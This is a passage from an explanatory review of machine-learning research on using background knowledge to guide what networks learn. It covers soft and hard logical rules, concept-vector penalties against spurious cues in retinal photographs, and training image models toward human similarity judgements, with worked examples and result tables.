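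The effect disappears when the network is certain. If both colours have readings of 1, only one combination has any weight, so Z_y and Z_all are equal and the loss is zero, even though the rule is broken. The product penalty would be at its highest in this case. Song and Hoehndorf acknowledge this limit. Their proof that the rules favour some shortcuts over others applies to Z_y alone, so it describes an influence during training, while the network is still unsure.

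In that proof, a reading scores exp(−β × its average violation). If the four pairs in the five-digit puzzle are equally common and in order, and β and λ are again 1, the correct reading never breaks the ordering rule and scores 1. Reading 2, 3, 4 as 3, 2, 3 breaks the rule for one pair in four and scores 0.78, and reading them as 4, 1, 2 breaks it for two pairs and scores 0.61. The soft rule therefore lowers the shortcuts' scores without excluding them.

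Adding up every combination would be slow with many concepts, since n yes-or-no concepts have 2ⁿ combinations. Song and Hoehndorf instead compile the rules once into a circuit, a network of additions and multiplications that takes the concept readings as inputs. Each multiplication combines parts that share no concepts, and the additions never count a combination twice. One pass through the circuit gives a total in time proportional to the circuit's size. Each reading can enter the circuit as a separate factor because the readings are independent.

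The circuits in these experiments were small. For sums of two digits, 20 yes-or-no concepts allow about a million combinations, but only 100 satisfy the rule that each picture shows exactly one digit. Compiling rules that share many concepts can take exponential time, and the experiments do not test that case.

### Driving scenes

Song and Hoehndorf tested the method on BDD-OIA, a collection of dashboard camera images. They used six concepts: red light, green light, pedestrian, rider, vehicle ahead and clear path. The car may go only if there is a green light or a clear path, and none of the other four concepts is present. Only three of the 64 combinations satisfy this, so the label "stop" fits the other 61 and gives very little information about which concepts are present.

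The table gives averages over ten runs for these scenes and for sums of two digits from 0 to 9. Only the fully supervised method trained with concept labels. Concept F1, the same kind of score as in the ChEBI experiment, measures how well a method recovers the concepts, and a perfect score is 1. Calibration error measures how far the network's confidence in its concept readings is from their accuracy. If its confidence in a group of readings is 90% and 60% of them are right, the gap for that group is 0.3.

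| Method | Driving: task accuracy | Driving: concept F1 | Driving: calibration error | Sums: task accuracy | Sums: concept F1 | Sums: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (adapted) | 0.766 | 0.309 | 0.346 | 0.526 | 0.215 | 0.137 |
| Task rules built into the output layer | 0.766 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.985 | 0.213 | 0.169 |
| Same background rules, made hard | 0.766 | 0.330 | 0.340 | 0.987 | 0.267 | 0.225 |
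| BEARS, one network | 0.765 | 0.330 | 0.326 | 0.985 | 0.212 | 0.170 |
| BEARS, three networks | 0.767 | 0.291 | 0.184 | 0.991 | 0.240 | 0.112 |
| Soft rules | 0.768 | 0.362 | 0.351 | 0.988 | 0.498 | 0.176 |
| Fully supervised | 0.770 | 0.456 | 0.126 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.001 |

On the driving scenes, the soft rules closed about a quarter of the gap between the best rivals and full supervision. Task accuracy was almost the same for every method, so it doesn't show which network learned better concepts. Even the fully supervised network scored only 0.456, perhaps because all the methods worked from fixed image features from another network.

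The soft rules also made the runs much more alike. Without them, F1 averaged 0.332 with a standard deviation of 0.041, so some runs probably scored above 0.362. With them, the standard deviation was about 0.001, and changing β from 0.25 to 4 made almost no difference. The rules apparently lead every run to nearly the same readings, which are somewhat better than the average without them but still often wrong.

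Both normalisers were necessary. When Song and Hoehndorf left out Z_all and trained on Z_y alone, concept F1 fell to 0.113, although task accuracy was still 0.766. The network probably raised Z_y by moving probability towards combinations that the rules favour, whatever the picture showed.

Song and Hoehndorf accepted a rule only if the true concept labels violated it less than 5% of the time. They did not use these labels in training, but most users would have no labels with which to repeat the check and would have to trust the experts who wrote the rules.

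### A rule made for the puzzle

The gain was much larger on digit sums, where concept F1 was 0.498, compared with 0.267 for the best rival. Song and Hoehndorf arranged each pair with the smaller digit first and added a soft rule that the first digit is not larger than the second. As they acknowledge, this rule is specific to the task. It describes how they built the data rather than a general property of digits.

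Removing rules one type at a time showed how much depended on it.

| Rules in use | Concept F1 |
|---|---|
| One digit per picture, odd and even digits, ordering | 0.498 |
| One digit per picture, odd and even digits | 0.260 |
| One digit per picture | 0.211 |
| None | 0.222 |

The rules about odd and even digits add little because they follow from what the digits are. A network that reads 4 as 5 can also report "odd" and still satisfy them. Such rules may make the background knowledge look richer without excluding any shortcut.

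The score of 0.498 comes directly from the network's readings. Song and Hoehndorf also computed a decoded score, using the circuit to find the most likely combination given the rules and the network's predicted sum. It averaged 0.915, and nine of the ten runs exceeded 0.85, which no run of the rival methods did. The fully supervised network had a decoded score of 0.933. If the nine good runs were similar, the tenth must have scored about a third.

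The decoded score partly reflects the rules, since a sum of 9 allows ten ordered pairs and the ordering rule favours five of them. Choosing the right pair from those five still depends on the network's readings, so they evidently contain more information than the direct score suggests. But anyone who reuses the network without the circuit gets the readings that scored 0.498.

Song and Hoehndorf attribute the gain to the ordering rule, which discourages a shortcut where the network swaps the two digits, for example reading (4,5) as (5,4). This explanation seems incomplete. If the network read each picture separately, the sums alone would determine every digit, so there would be no such shortcut to remove. If it could use both pictures at once, it could still read every pair with a sum of 9 as (4,5), which satisfies the ordering rule. The hard version, which they describe as using the same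 rules, should also exclude swaps completely, yet its decoded score was only 0.257. The rule clearly helped, but probably by changing how training proceeded rather than by leaving just one solution.

They also ran the five-digit puzzle, where soft rules raised concept F1 to 0.403, compared with 0.298 for the best competing method and 0.703 for full supervision. Their list of training pairs for this experiment includes pairs in both orders, such as (2,3) and (3,2), and they don't make clear whether they sorted the digits within each pair. If they didn't, the ordering rule was false for three of the seven pairs, and misreading the digits 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3 would have broken the rule less often than reading them correctly.

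In a further test, networks trained on sums up to 8 were tested on sums from 9 to 18. Accuracy fell from 0.991 to 0.014 with soft rules, and even the fully supervised network reached only 0.259. The digit 9 can't appear in a sum of 8 or less, so part of this failure isn't due to shortcuts. Still, the ordering rule gave no useful protection against the distribution shift.

Concept labels helped far more than rules. When the only rule was that each picture contains one digit, adding some concept labels to the training raised F1 from 0.211 to 0.895. Marconato and colleagues had found a similar benefit on BDD-OIA with 21 concepts. Labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score there from 39.4 to 60.5 out of 100, though its score for the car's actions fell from 71.4 to 68.2.

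Soft rules did not make the networks' confidence match their accuracy any better. On the driving scenes, they had the highest calibration error of all the methods, and it rose slightly as Song and Hoehndorf increased β. BEARS with three networks had about half that error but three times as many parameters. The two methods could complement each other, since soft rules use knowledge to choose a reading and BEARS indicates where that choice remains uncertain.

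### When a rule is false

The main theoretical argument for soft rules is that people make mistakes when they write rules. Suppose someone adds the false rule that a traffic light always has red or green on, and a training picture shows a broken light with the label "off". Only one combination, with neither colour on, gives that label. A hard rule gives this combination a weight of zero, so Z_y is also zero. The correct label is then impossible, and the picture provides no gradient to correct the network. A soft rule only lowers the combination's weight.

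Song and Hoehndorf prove a limit on this harm. If false rules change the total penalty of every combination by at most ε, the logarithm of a combination's probability under the rules changes by at most 2βε. Half of this bound comes from the combination's own weight and half from the total that the weight is divided by. With β and ε both equal to 1, a false rule can make a combination at most e², or about 7.4, times less likely, whereas there is no limit for a hard rule.

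One of their experiments shows a milder form of the damage. Three pictures represent the bits a, b and d, and the label is 1 if a and b are both 1 or if d is 0. The benchmark's rules require a to be 0 and forbid b and d from both being 1, but a fifth of the training examples break them. Concept F1 was 0.520 with the rules imposed as hard rules, 0.780 with them as soft rules and 0.776 without them. Task accuracy was above 0.999 in all three cases. Each label still had at least one permitted combination, so the network could always answer correctly by misreading the bits. The hard rules never allow a to be 1, so the network could not learn to recognise that value.

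The limit on harm from soft rules applies to probabilities and does not guarantee that the network learns the right concepts. In the five-digit puzzle, a false rule might require the first digit to be at least as large as the second. The correct reading breaks this rule for three of the four pairs, while each of the two shortcuts breaks it for only one. With the same β and λ as before, the correct reading scores 0.47 and both shortcuts score 0.78, a small change that reverses the order of preference.

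Song and Hoehndorf found the same weakness when they added a rule designed to favour a shortcut in the digit sums. The more weight they gave this rule, the more the decoded readings shifted towards the shortcut. When they deleted soft rules at random, performance declined gradually. This is a much easier test, because deleting rules removes true information without adding anything false. They suggest learning how reliable each rule is, since all rules currently have the same fixed strength.

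### Guaranteed consistency

Hard rules work well when they are certainly true and every concept has labels. Song and Hoehndorf adapted their hard version from the approach in *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari, 2026), which compiles an ontology into a circuit. The network sets the circuit's weights. The circuit gives nonzero probability only to combinations that satisfy the ontology, so its most likely combination is always consistent.

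The paper's own example is a program that extracts facts about music from biographies. In its ontology, only artists can influence artists, so the program can never report that a record label influenced a band. The experiments used four artificial datasets generated from a random ontology, with training on 1,000 labelled examples from each. The table gives the range of results over the four datasets.

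| Method | Consistent predictions | Completely correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.7–30.7% | 6.1–30.6% |
| Semantic loss | 97.8–100% | 6.1–31.1% |
| DeepProbLog | 99.8–100% | 2.1–5.1% |
| Hard layer | 100% | 21.9–50.0% |

The semantic loss made nearly all predictions consistent but barely increased the number that were correct. The hard layer improved both consistency and accuracy, partly because it can represent dependencies between labels, whereas the ordinary network and the semantic loss treat labels as independent. In a variant where the program was already given the class of each artist and record label, the semantic loss made little difference even to consistency, while the hard layer still guaranteed it.

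These rules were guaranteed to be true of the data because Lazzari and colleagues generated it with the same circuit. The concepts were labelled outputs of the network, so training directly penalised every wrong concept prediction, even if it satisfied the rules. Even so, at least half of the hard layer's predictions that satisfied the rules contained a mistake.

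## Signs of eye disease as targets for hidden activations

For the driving scenes, concept labels improved the concept readings more than rules did. In medicine such labels are expensive, because a specialist has to outline each sign of disease by hand. In August 2025, Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues proposed a method that needs few of them, LCRReg (latent concept representation regularisation), in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*. LCRReg computes concept vectors from a small set of outlined images. It then trains a network on ordinary images, which need only a diagnosis, and penalises hidden activations that point away from those vectors. The background knowledge here is a doctor's knowledge of which signs matter, rather than a rule that links concepts.

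The method was tested mainly on diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. An early sign is the microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that looks like a red dot in a photograph of the retina. A network trained to separate healthy from diseased retinas may learn to recognise these dots, but it may also learn some feature of the camera or clinic that happens to accompany the diagnosis in the training data. Researchers call this a spurious correlation, and a network that relies on one can fail on images from another hospital.

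### Pasting lesions onto healthy retinas

A retina with one kind of lesion often has others, so a concept vector computed from real photographs might represent a mixture of lesion types. Corbetta and colleagues therefore made their own examples in pairs, starting each pair from a photograph of a healthy retina.

For the image with the concept, they cut the outlined lesions out of photographs of diseased retinas and pasted them onto the healthy one. For the image without it, they instead pasted on patches from the same positions in other healthy retinas. Both images therefore contain the seams and colour mismatches that pasting leaves, and they differ mainly in the lesions. This removes much of the problem that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found in ordinary photographs, where probes for objects partly learned the backgrounds.

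The outlines came from FGADR, a collection of retinal photographs with every lesion marked, and the researchers made 128 pairs. To check the pairs, they trained a classifier on a network's activations to distinguish the two kinds of image. The classifier did little better than guessing when each image contained lesions from only one diseased retina. It was much more accurate with lesions from five retinas, and more accurate still with ten. But the researchers acknowledge that images with lesions from ten retinas look less natural. The resulting vector may also represent a dense scatter of lesions better than the few dots of early disease.

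They compared four ways of turning the pairs into a concept representation. The first is the usual vector from a linear classifier. The second is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. The third is a regression vector, which uses images scored by the share of pixels that lesions cover, so it points towards "more lesion". The fourth is a classifier with a curved boundary, which has no single direction.

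### Turning activations towards the concept

With vectors, the penalty depends on the angle between an activation and the span of the concept vectors. The span contains every point that can be reached by adding multiples of the vectors. For one vector it is a line through zero, and for two it is usually a plane. If a is the activation and p is the nearest point to it in the span, the penalty is:

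penalty = 1 − (a · p) / (|a| × |p|)

Suppose a layer has two hidden values, the microaneurysm vector is (1, 0), and a photograph produces the activation a = (3, 4). The nearest point to a on the line through the microaneurysm vector is p = (3, 0). The product a · p is 9 and the lengths of a and p are 5 and 3, so the penalty is 1 − 9/15 = 0.4. Its gradient with respect to a is (−0.128, 0.096). Subtracting 10 times this gradient would move the activation to (4.28, 3.04), where the penalty is about 0.18.

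The step turns the activation towards the line and lengthens it only slightly, from 5 to 5.25. If the penalty were on the distance to the line, the network could reduce it by shrinking all its activations. Shrinking the original activation to (0.6, 0.8) would cut the distance from 4 to 0.8 but leave the angle and the cosine penalty unchanged. Corbetta and colleagues chose the cosine for this reason.

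The penalty applies to every training photograph and needs no concept labels. An activation of (−3, 4) also has a penalty of 0.4, and training would turn it towards the negative end of the line. The penalty discourages everything in the layer that is unrelated to the concept vectors, without teaching the network which retinas have microaneurysms. If the penalty fell to zero with a single concept, the layer could pass on only one number per image, the activation's position along the line. The network could still use that number for a spurious cue, which would be a form of leakage.

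A curved boundary has no vectors to project onto, so Corbetta and colleagues designed a second loss based on an activation's distance d from the boundary. They describe it as penalising activations close to the boundary, where it is unclear whether the concept is present. The formula they print does the opposite:

loss = −average of |exp(−d/c)|

The constant c sets how quickly the effect fades with distance. If d is positive on the side with the concept and c is 1, the loss is −1 at the boundary, −0.14 at a distance of 2 on the side with the concept, and −7.4 at the same distance on the other side. Training lowers the loss, so it would push activations away from the concept, across the boundary and ever further beyond it. The stated purpose requires exp(−|d|/c), without the leading minus sign, which is 1 at the boundary and 0.14 at a distance of 2 on either side. The printed version is probably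 a misprint, because networks trained with this loss did improve, but it is unclear from the paper which version the training used.

### A stripe that disappears

The researchers first tested the method on artificial images of coloured shapes, where they could control the spurious cue. They trained a ResNet18 network on 300 images to detect squares. In training, the squares always came with diagonal stripes, so the network could do well by detecting stripes. In the test images, the squares did not come with stripes.

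Over 20 runs, networks with the penalty were more accurate on the test images than networks without it. They were also more accurate at detecting two shapes, counting squares and recognising three shapes, even though the researchers had chosen the settings for the single-square task. The improvements with the cosine penalty were statistically significant for two of the vector types. The boundary-based loss helped less, and its relative benefit declined as the tasks became harder.

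In this experiment, the penalty acted on one of two parallel branches whose outputs the network adds together. The architecture still allowed information about stripes to pass through the other branch, though the improvement suggests that the network didn't fully use this route.

Corbetta and colleagues also tried training in three stages. The network first learned the task, then trained on the concept penalty alone, and finally relearned the task using only the layers above the penalised one. They hoped that separating the two losses would reduce leakage, but the network did significantly worse than when it trained on both together. This is probably because nothing in the second stage rewards the network for keeping images distinguishable. It could satisfy the penalty by giving every image the same activation on the line.

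### Markers that switch sides

For the retinal test, the researchers added artificial markers to photographs from APTOS, a public collection, that indicated which retinas were diseased. They tested each network on photographs with the same markers, with the markers reversed, and without markers. Reversing the markers is the hardest test, because a network that relies on them will get nearly every answer wrong.

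The table shows results for four networks trained only on photographs that followed the marker pattern. Each cell gives balanced accuracy without the penalty, then with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on healthy and diseased retinas, so guessing gives 50%.

| Network | Parameters | Reversed markers | Same markers as in training | No markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 8.0 million | 43.7 → 65.7 | 99.1 → 93.8 | 88.9 → 85.3 |
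| ResNet18 | 11.6 million | 14.8 → 31.5 | 99.7 → 99.5 | 75.3 → 80.1 |
| InceptionV3 | 23.9 million | 18.0 → 49.1 | 97.2 → 80.5 | 79.7 → 66.3 |
| ResNet152 | 60.2 million | 14.6 → 16.8 | 99.7 → 99.3 | 84.8 → 82.3 |

A score far below 50 rises even when a network just gets worse at its task and guesses more, so the large gains for three of the networks in the first column could overstate the penalty's benefit. Averaging the scores for reversed and unchanged markers corrects for this. A network that used only the markers would average 50, and so would one that guessed, so anything above 50 must come from the retina itself. The average rose from 71 to 80 for DenseNet121, from 57 to 65 for ResNet18 and from 58 to 65 for InceptionV3, which shows that the penalty made these networks rely more on the retina. With reversed markers, however, only DenseNet121 did better than guessing.

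ResNet152 hardly changed on either measure. Corbetta and colleagues suggest the penalty is too weak for larger networks, which may be right. But InceptionV3 is the second largest of the four, and its score with reversed markers rose the most, so something other than size could be responsible. Corbetta and colleagues also report that none of the four improvements was statistically significant by itself.

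### Validation that rewards the spurious cue

The researchers had to choose the weight of the penalty, when to start applying it, and how often to recompute the concept vectors. They first followed the usual method of trying many settings and keeping those with the best results on validation data, which are examples held back from training. The chosen settings made the networks hardly more robust than before.

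An automatic search would select little or no penalty, because validation data from the same collection contain the same markers, and the table of results shows that the penalty lowered every network's score on photographs with those markers. Removing the markers from the validation data would not have been enough, since three of the four networks still did better without the penalty on photographs that had no markers. The penalty clearly helps only in the test with reversed markers, and constructing such a test requires knowing what the spurious cue is.

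They got around this by reusing settings from the artificial shapes, with a penalty weight of 100 from the start of training. At that weight, a photograph with a penalty of 0.4, as in the example above, would add 40 to the loss, while guessing between two classes adds only about 0.7. With these settings, networks did much better on reversed markers, and the ordinary classifier-based vector gave the best results.

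A hospital doesn't usually know which cue its network has picked up, so it couldn't choose its settings this way. Corbetta and colleagues propose validating on data that imitate a distribution shift. Data from another hospital could work, as long as they don't contain the same cue.

### Concept vectors that move

As training changes a network's weights, the same lesions produce different activations, and a concept vector computed earlier may no longer represent them. Recomputing the vector after every pass through the data seems the obvious remedy.

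On the artificial shapes, however, frequent recomputation made training unstable, and computing the vectors once at the start worked best. Corbetta and colleagues attribute this to the penalty turning the activations towards the current vector, after which recomputation gives a different vector and the network has to turn them again. They suggest a moving average, which would let the vector change gradually.

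The success of fixed vectors raises a doubt about what they represent. In the retinal experiments, the vectors came from a network trained on everyday photographs from ImageNet, before it had learned anything from retinas. The researchers measured how well activations separated the pasted lesions, but in networks already trained on retinal photographs. They do not report whether the original vector still separated images with lesions from those without at the end of training. The pairs of pasted images would have been enough for this direct test of concept recovery.

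The evidence about what the network relies on is a set of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that most affect the answer. In the examples shown, the markers affected the penalised network's answers less. This supports the claim that the network is more robust, but does not establish that a position along the vector indicates microaneurysms.

### Retinas from other collections

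Artificial markers are an extreme case, so the researchers also trained networks on unaltered APTOS photographs and tested them on five other collections. They compared the penalty with a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which predicts the diagnosis from the projection of a trained network's activations onto the concept vectors, then fits a correction for whatever the concepts miss. The two methods can be combined, because the penalty acts during training and the bottleneck model is applied afterwards. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over five runs.

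| Test collection | Ordinary network | With penalty | Post-hoc model | Post-hoc model with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS (training source) | 96.8 | 94.7 | 96.4 | 95.2 |
| RLDR | 52.06 | 51.75 | 54.14 | 54.58 |
| IDRiD | 68.67 | 69.48 | 69.04 | 71.85 |
| DEEPDR | 55.83 | 58.33 | 62.26 | 62.85 |
| DDR | 57.17 | 59.70 | 60.38 | 61.84 |
| EYEPACS | 52.10 | 52.31 | 53.08 | 54.79 |
| Average of the five | 57.17 | 58.31 | 59.78 | 61.18 |

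The penalty raised average accuracy outside the training source by 1.1 points for the ordinary network and 1.4 points for the post-hoc model, but lowered accuracy on the training source by 2.1 and 1.2 points respectively. On RLDR, it made the ordinary network slightly worse. Chance is 50, so every version performed poorly on most of the collections. The ordinary network scored about 40 points lower outside its training source than on it. The penalty recovered about one of those points, while the post-hoc model without the penalty recovered more than twice as much and lost only 0.4 points on APTOS.

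Corbetta and colleagues call the improvement modest but statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.0058. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the ten differences in the table, five for each kind of model, gives almost exactly this value. The test treats the ten differences as independent, although each collection appears twice. Run separately on the five differences for each kind of model, it gives a p-value of about 0.19 for the ordinary network and about 0.06 for the post-hoc model. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but five collections are too few to be confident that it would appear in a sixth.

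### Whether the medical knowledge matters

Two simpler methods use the same kind of knowledge. In multitask learning, the network also predicts from its final hidden layer whether the concept is present. The linear-probe version makes the same prediction from the intermediate layer that the penalty would act on. Comparing it with the penalty tests whether an extra output on that layer would work as well as concept vectors. Corbetta and colleagues report that the penalty outperformed both methods, but they don't give the scores in a table, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

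The two-value example suggests why. Suppose the second value represents the marker. At (3, 4), a probe can predict the microaneurysm correctly from the first value, so its loss doesn't push the network to change the second. The cosine penalty falls only if the second value shrinks relative to the first. The penalty therefore removes information that doesn't lie along the concept vectors, while learning to predict a concept adds information to the layer.

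But a penalty of this kind would remove information even if it used a random direction instead of the microaneurysm vector. The layer would still have to compress each photograph into little more than one number, and this alone might weaken the influence of a marker. Corbetta and colleagues report no run with random directions, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from medical knowledge and how much from the compression.

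In the marker experiments, the post-hoc model without its correction used only the concept projections and did no better than chance. The vectors may well have captured microaneurysms poorly, since good vectors should have produced projections that carried some information about the disease. During training with the penalty, the network can change what a fixed direction represents, so the direction may help even if it represented the concept poorly at the start.

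Regularising hidden layers can also help when it involves no named concepts. In *SegReg*, Vaish, Ranem and colleagues (2026) regularised the internal feature maps of networks that outline the prostate, the heart and the hippocampus in medical scans. They report consistently better performance on data from new sources. SegReg's task and penalty differ from LCRReg's, but its results are another reason to compare LCRReg with an uninformative version of itself.

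It would also help to measure what remains in the hidden layer. In *MIMM-X*, Fay (2025) runs a similar set of tests on medical images, with the training correlations kept, inverted or balanced out, and then checks whether the features used for the diagnosis can predict the spurious attribute. Applying this last test to LCRReg would show whether the penalty had removed the marker from the layer or only reduced its effect on the answer.

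### Lesion evidence without outlines

No independent replication of LCRReg seems to have appeared by October 2026, but researchers have continued to use signs of disease to constrain hidden values. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) constrains a map instead of the activations. The map shows how much each part of an image contributes to the answer, and the method rewards contributions from regions that contain relevant concepts and penalises those from elsewhere. This alone severely reduced accuracy, so the method also needs a loss that keeps the network's answers close to the original ones. LCRReg has a similar trade-off, and only the ordinary classification loss protects its accuracy.

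*Look at What Matters* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor for retinas. It trains a network to grade diabetic retinopathy from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe), using only the grades as labels and no outlines. The network learns prototypes, which are points in its hidden space that stand for recurring visual patterns, some of lesions and others of normal background. It divides each location in the photograph among the prototypes, giving larger shares to those closer to the location's activation.

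The background knowledge comes from the definition of the grades. A retina of grade 0 should show no lesions, one of grade 2 or higher should show some, and lesions should cover only a small part of it. If t is the average of the strongest lesion responses in a photograph, the first two facts become:

penalty for grade 0 = max(0, t − 0.2)

penalty for grades 2 to 4 = max(0, 0.5 − t)

A response of 0.35 would have a penalty of 0.15 in either a healthy or a diseased retina, but training would lower the response in the healthy one and raise it in the diseased one. LCRReg's cosine penalty doesn't make this distinction. A third term limits the average response over the whole retina. Zhang and colleagues exempt grade 1 from the first two terms because its microaneurysms may be too small for the network's feature maps to resolve.

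The method combines these soft constraints with a hard one. The network computes the severity score as a weighted sum of 14 lesion responses, with no negative weights, and the grade depends only on that score. In LCRReg, later layers can use any information that the penalty fails to remove. Here, later layers receive only the lesion responses, although those responses could still carry information about things other than lesions.

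Zhang and colleagues tested their method on each of six collections in turn, after training on the other five. They measured agreement with the true grades by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and counts large errors more heavily than small ones. Their method averaged 0.761, compared with 0.725 for the best competing method and 0.710 for ordinary training. It came first on three collections and second, sometimes tied, on the other three.

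Even ordinary training did well here on unfamiliar collections, whereas the networks trained on APTOS alone often performed close to chance. The tasks and scores differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but training on five sources instead of one probably explains much of the difference. Using five sources may also make validation more reliable. Like the first LCRReg search, Zhang and colleagues chose between versions of their network using held-back data from the training sources, but a cue found in only one of the five collections would help less on the other four.

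They also report that the lesion responses coincide with real lesions and that removing prototypes affects the grades. These checks are essential because the network could satisfy all three constraints through a reasoning shortcut, such as relying on a small marker present only in photographs of diseased retinas. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty for prototypes that respond at the same position in different photographs. This should discourage prototypes from relying on a marker that always appears in the same corner, but not on one whose position varies.

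## Human similarity judgements as a target for image representations

The rules for grading retinas each concern a single photograph, but background knowledge can also concern how pictures relate to one another. Most people would agree that a lizard is more like a dog than a fern, even if the photographs of the lizard and the fern have similar colours and textures. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, trained image networks so that the similarities between their hidden activations agree with such judgements.

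One of their networks, an image classifier, originally gave lizards activations close to those of some plants and fruits. Ordinary training allows this because a classifier only has to keep its classes apart, in any arrangement. More of the same training doesn't reliably help. According to *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), larger classifiers recognised images more accurately but did not consistently match human similarity judgements more closely.

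### Choosing the odd one out

The human judgements come from THINGS, a public dataset in which 12,340 people made 4.7 million choices about photographs of 1,854 objects. For each choice, a person looked at three photographs and picked the odd one out, which also showed which two they considered most alike. They did not have to name a concept.

To get a comparable choice from a network, the researchers multiply the activations for two pictures value by value and add up the results. This dot product is the similarity S of the pair. For pictures i, j and k:

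probability that k is the odd one out = exp(S_ij) / (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk))

Suppose the pictures show a dog, a lizard and a fern, and the network's similarities are those in the table.

| Pair | Similarity | exp(similarity) | Odd one out | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard and fern | 2 | 7.39 | Dog | 0.67 |
| Dog and lizard | 1 | 2.72 | Fern | 0.24 |
| Dog and fern | 0 | 1.00 | Lizard | 0.09 |

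If a person picked the fern, the loss is the negative logarithm of 0.24, or about 1.41. Its gradient is −0.76 with respect to the similarity of dog and lizard, 0.67 for lizard and fern, and 0.09 for dog and fern. Training therefore moves the lizard closer to the dog and further from the fern.

This loss never quite reaches zero. However similar the dog and the lizard become, the network can still lower it a little by making them more similar, and nothing in the loss preserves the differences between them.

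### When all animals look alike

Those differences matter for most other tasks, as Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) found in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*. They left the networks unchanged and learned a linear transformation of the final activations, x′ = Wx + b, that made the odd-one-out choices match those in THINGS. The table compares two such transformations with the original activations of one of the networks, CLIP ViT-L/14, which was trained to match images with their captions. The naive transformation is trained only to agree with people, with a general penalty on large weights. The other, called gLocal, is also trained to preserve local structure.

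| Measure | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on THINGS | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Accuracy with five labelled pictures per class | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| Distance between otter and warthog | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Distance between cat and traffic light | 0.29 | 1.38 | 0.98 |

Originally, the cat was slightly closer to the traffic light than the otter was to the warthog. The naive transformation corrected this but almost merged the otter with the warthog. Because THINGS combines objects at random, a triplet rarely contains two similar animals, and broad category usually determines the choice. The transformation could therefore discard details such as pose and colour without reducing agreement with human judgements. Only 12% of images kept the same nearest neighbour.

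gLocal minimises a sum of three terms:

(1 − α) × disagreement with people + α × change in neighbours + λ × departure of W from plain rescaling

For the second term, the researchers turn each image's similarities to all the others into probabilities, so that its nearest neighbours count most. The term penalises any change in these probabilities. The third term keeps W close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which would rescale all activations equally. With gLocal, 76% of images kept their nearest neighbour, and agreement with people was almost as high as with the naive transformation.

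The repair did not work for every network. ResNet-50, a classifier trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, improved from 49.3% to 59.2% on a test with 13 very broad categories, but fell from 47.2% to 44.3% on SUN397, which has 397 kinds of scene. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that a linear transformation can rearrange only the concepts a network has already learned, and that classifiers may lack some concepts that people use.

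### A teacher that generates judgements

The researchers had to retrain the networks to change them more than a linear transformation can, but 1,854 pictures are too few for that. When they trained two networks directly on the THINGS choices, accuracy on ImageNet with one labelled picture per class almost always fell below that of the original network. In the 2025 study, they therefore used the human choices to build a teacher model, which generated similarity judgements for many more images.

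The teacher is a large version of SigLIP, another network that matches images with text. The researchers fitted a linear transformation to its activations, keeping W close to plain rescaling as before. They also replaced each choice in THINGS with estimated probabilities for all three choices, so that the teacher could learn which triplets people find ambiguous. The transformation raised the teacher's agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%. The estimated maximum agreement is 66.7%, because people often disagree with one another.

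They then used the teacher's activations to sort ImageNet's 1.28 million training images into 500 clusters. A program drew 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and the teacher assigned probabilities to the three choices. The resulting dataset, called AligNet, contains the teacher's predictions of human judgements and no new judgements from people.

In the last step, they trained other networks, the students, to reproduce these probabilities. The loss for a triplet is:

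sum over the three choices of teacher's probability × log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

Suppose the teacher's probabilities for the fern, the dog and the lizard being the odd one out are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. A student with the probabilities in the first table would have a loss of about 0.70. This loss reaches zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, so, unlike the loss for a single human choice, it does not keep pushing the dog and the lizard together. In the actual training, the researchers divide the student's similarities by 100 before computing its probabilities. A second term penalises changes to the student's parameters, which helps it keep what it has already learned.

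### Agreement at three levels

THINGS mostly tests broad categories, so the researchers collected a new set of judgements called Levels, in which 473 people judged triplets of images, with five people judging each triplet. Some triplets show three different kinds of thing, some show three pictures of the same kind, and some show two of one kind and one of another. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same study, gives the results for each student. The table shows how often each student's choice matched that of most people, before and after training on AligNet. Guessing would give 33%.

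| Network | Original training | Three different kinds | Three of the same kind | Two and one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled photographs | 40.1 → 67.1 | 51.3 → 58.9 | 92.2 → 93.8 |
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 36.1 → 67.7 | 46.0 → 60.0 | 88.7 → 94.0 |
| ViT-L | Labelled photographs | 35.5 → 68.6 | 40.8 → 59.5 | 93.7 → 94.2 |
| CapPa | Writing captions | 43.0 → 66.1 | 49.4 → 60.2 | 70.4 → 93.1 |
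| DINOv1 | Images without labels | 52.4 → 65.7 | 62.9 → 62.9 | 90.1 → 94.0 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 57.4 → 68.6 | 57.7 → 62.2 | 89.7 → 93.5 |
| SigLIP | Matching images with text | 46.9 → 68.5 | 53.4 → 60.9 | 82.0 → 93.8 |
| One person compared with the other four | | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

The improvement was largest for broad distinctions, where some of the classifiers had done little better than guessing. Agreement also rose for pictures of the same kind in all but one network, although THINGS contains hardly any judgements of that sort. The students scored higher than people in two columns, but this doesn't mean that they judge similarity better, because the human figure compares one person with the majority of the other four, and an individual's choices vary more than a majority's.

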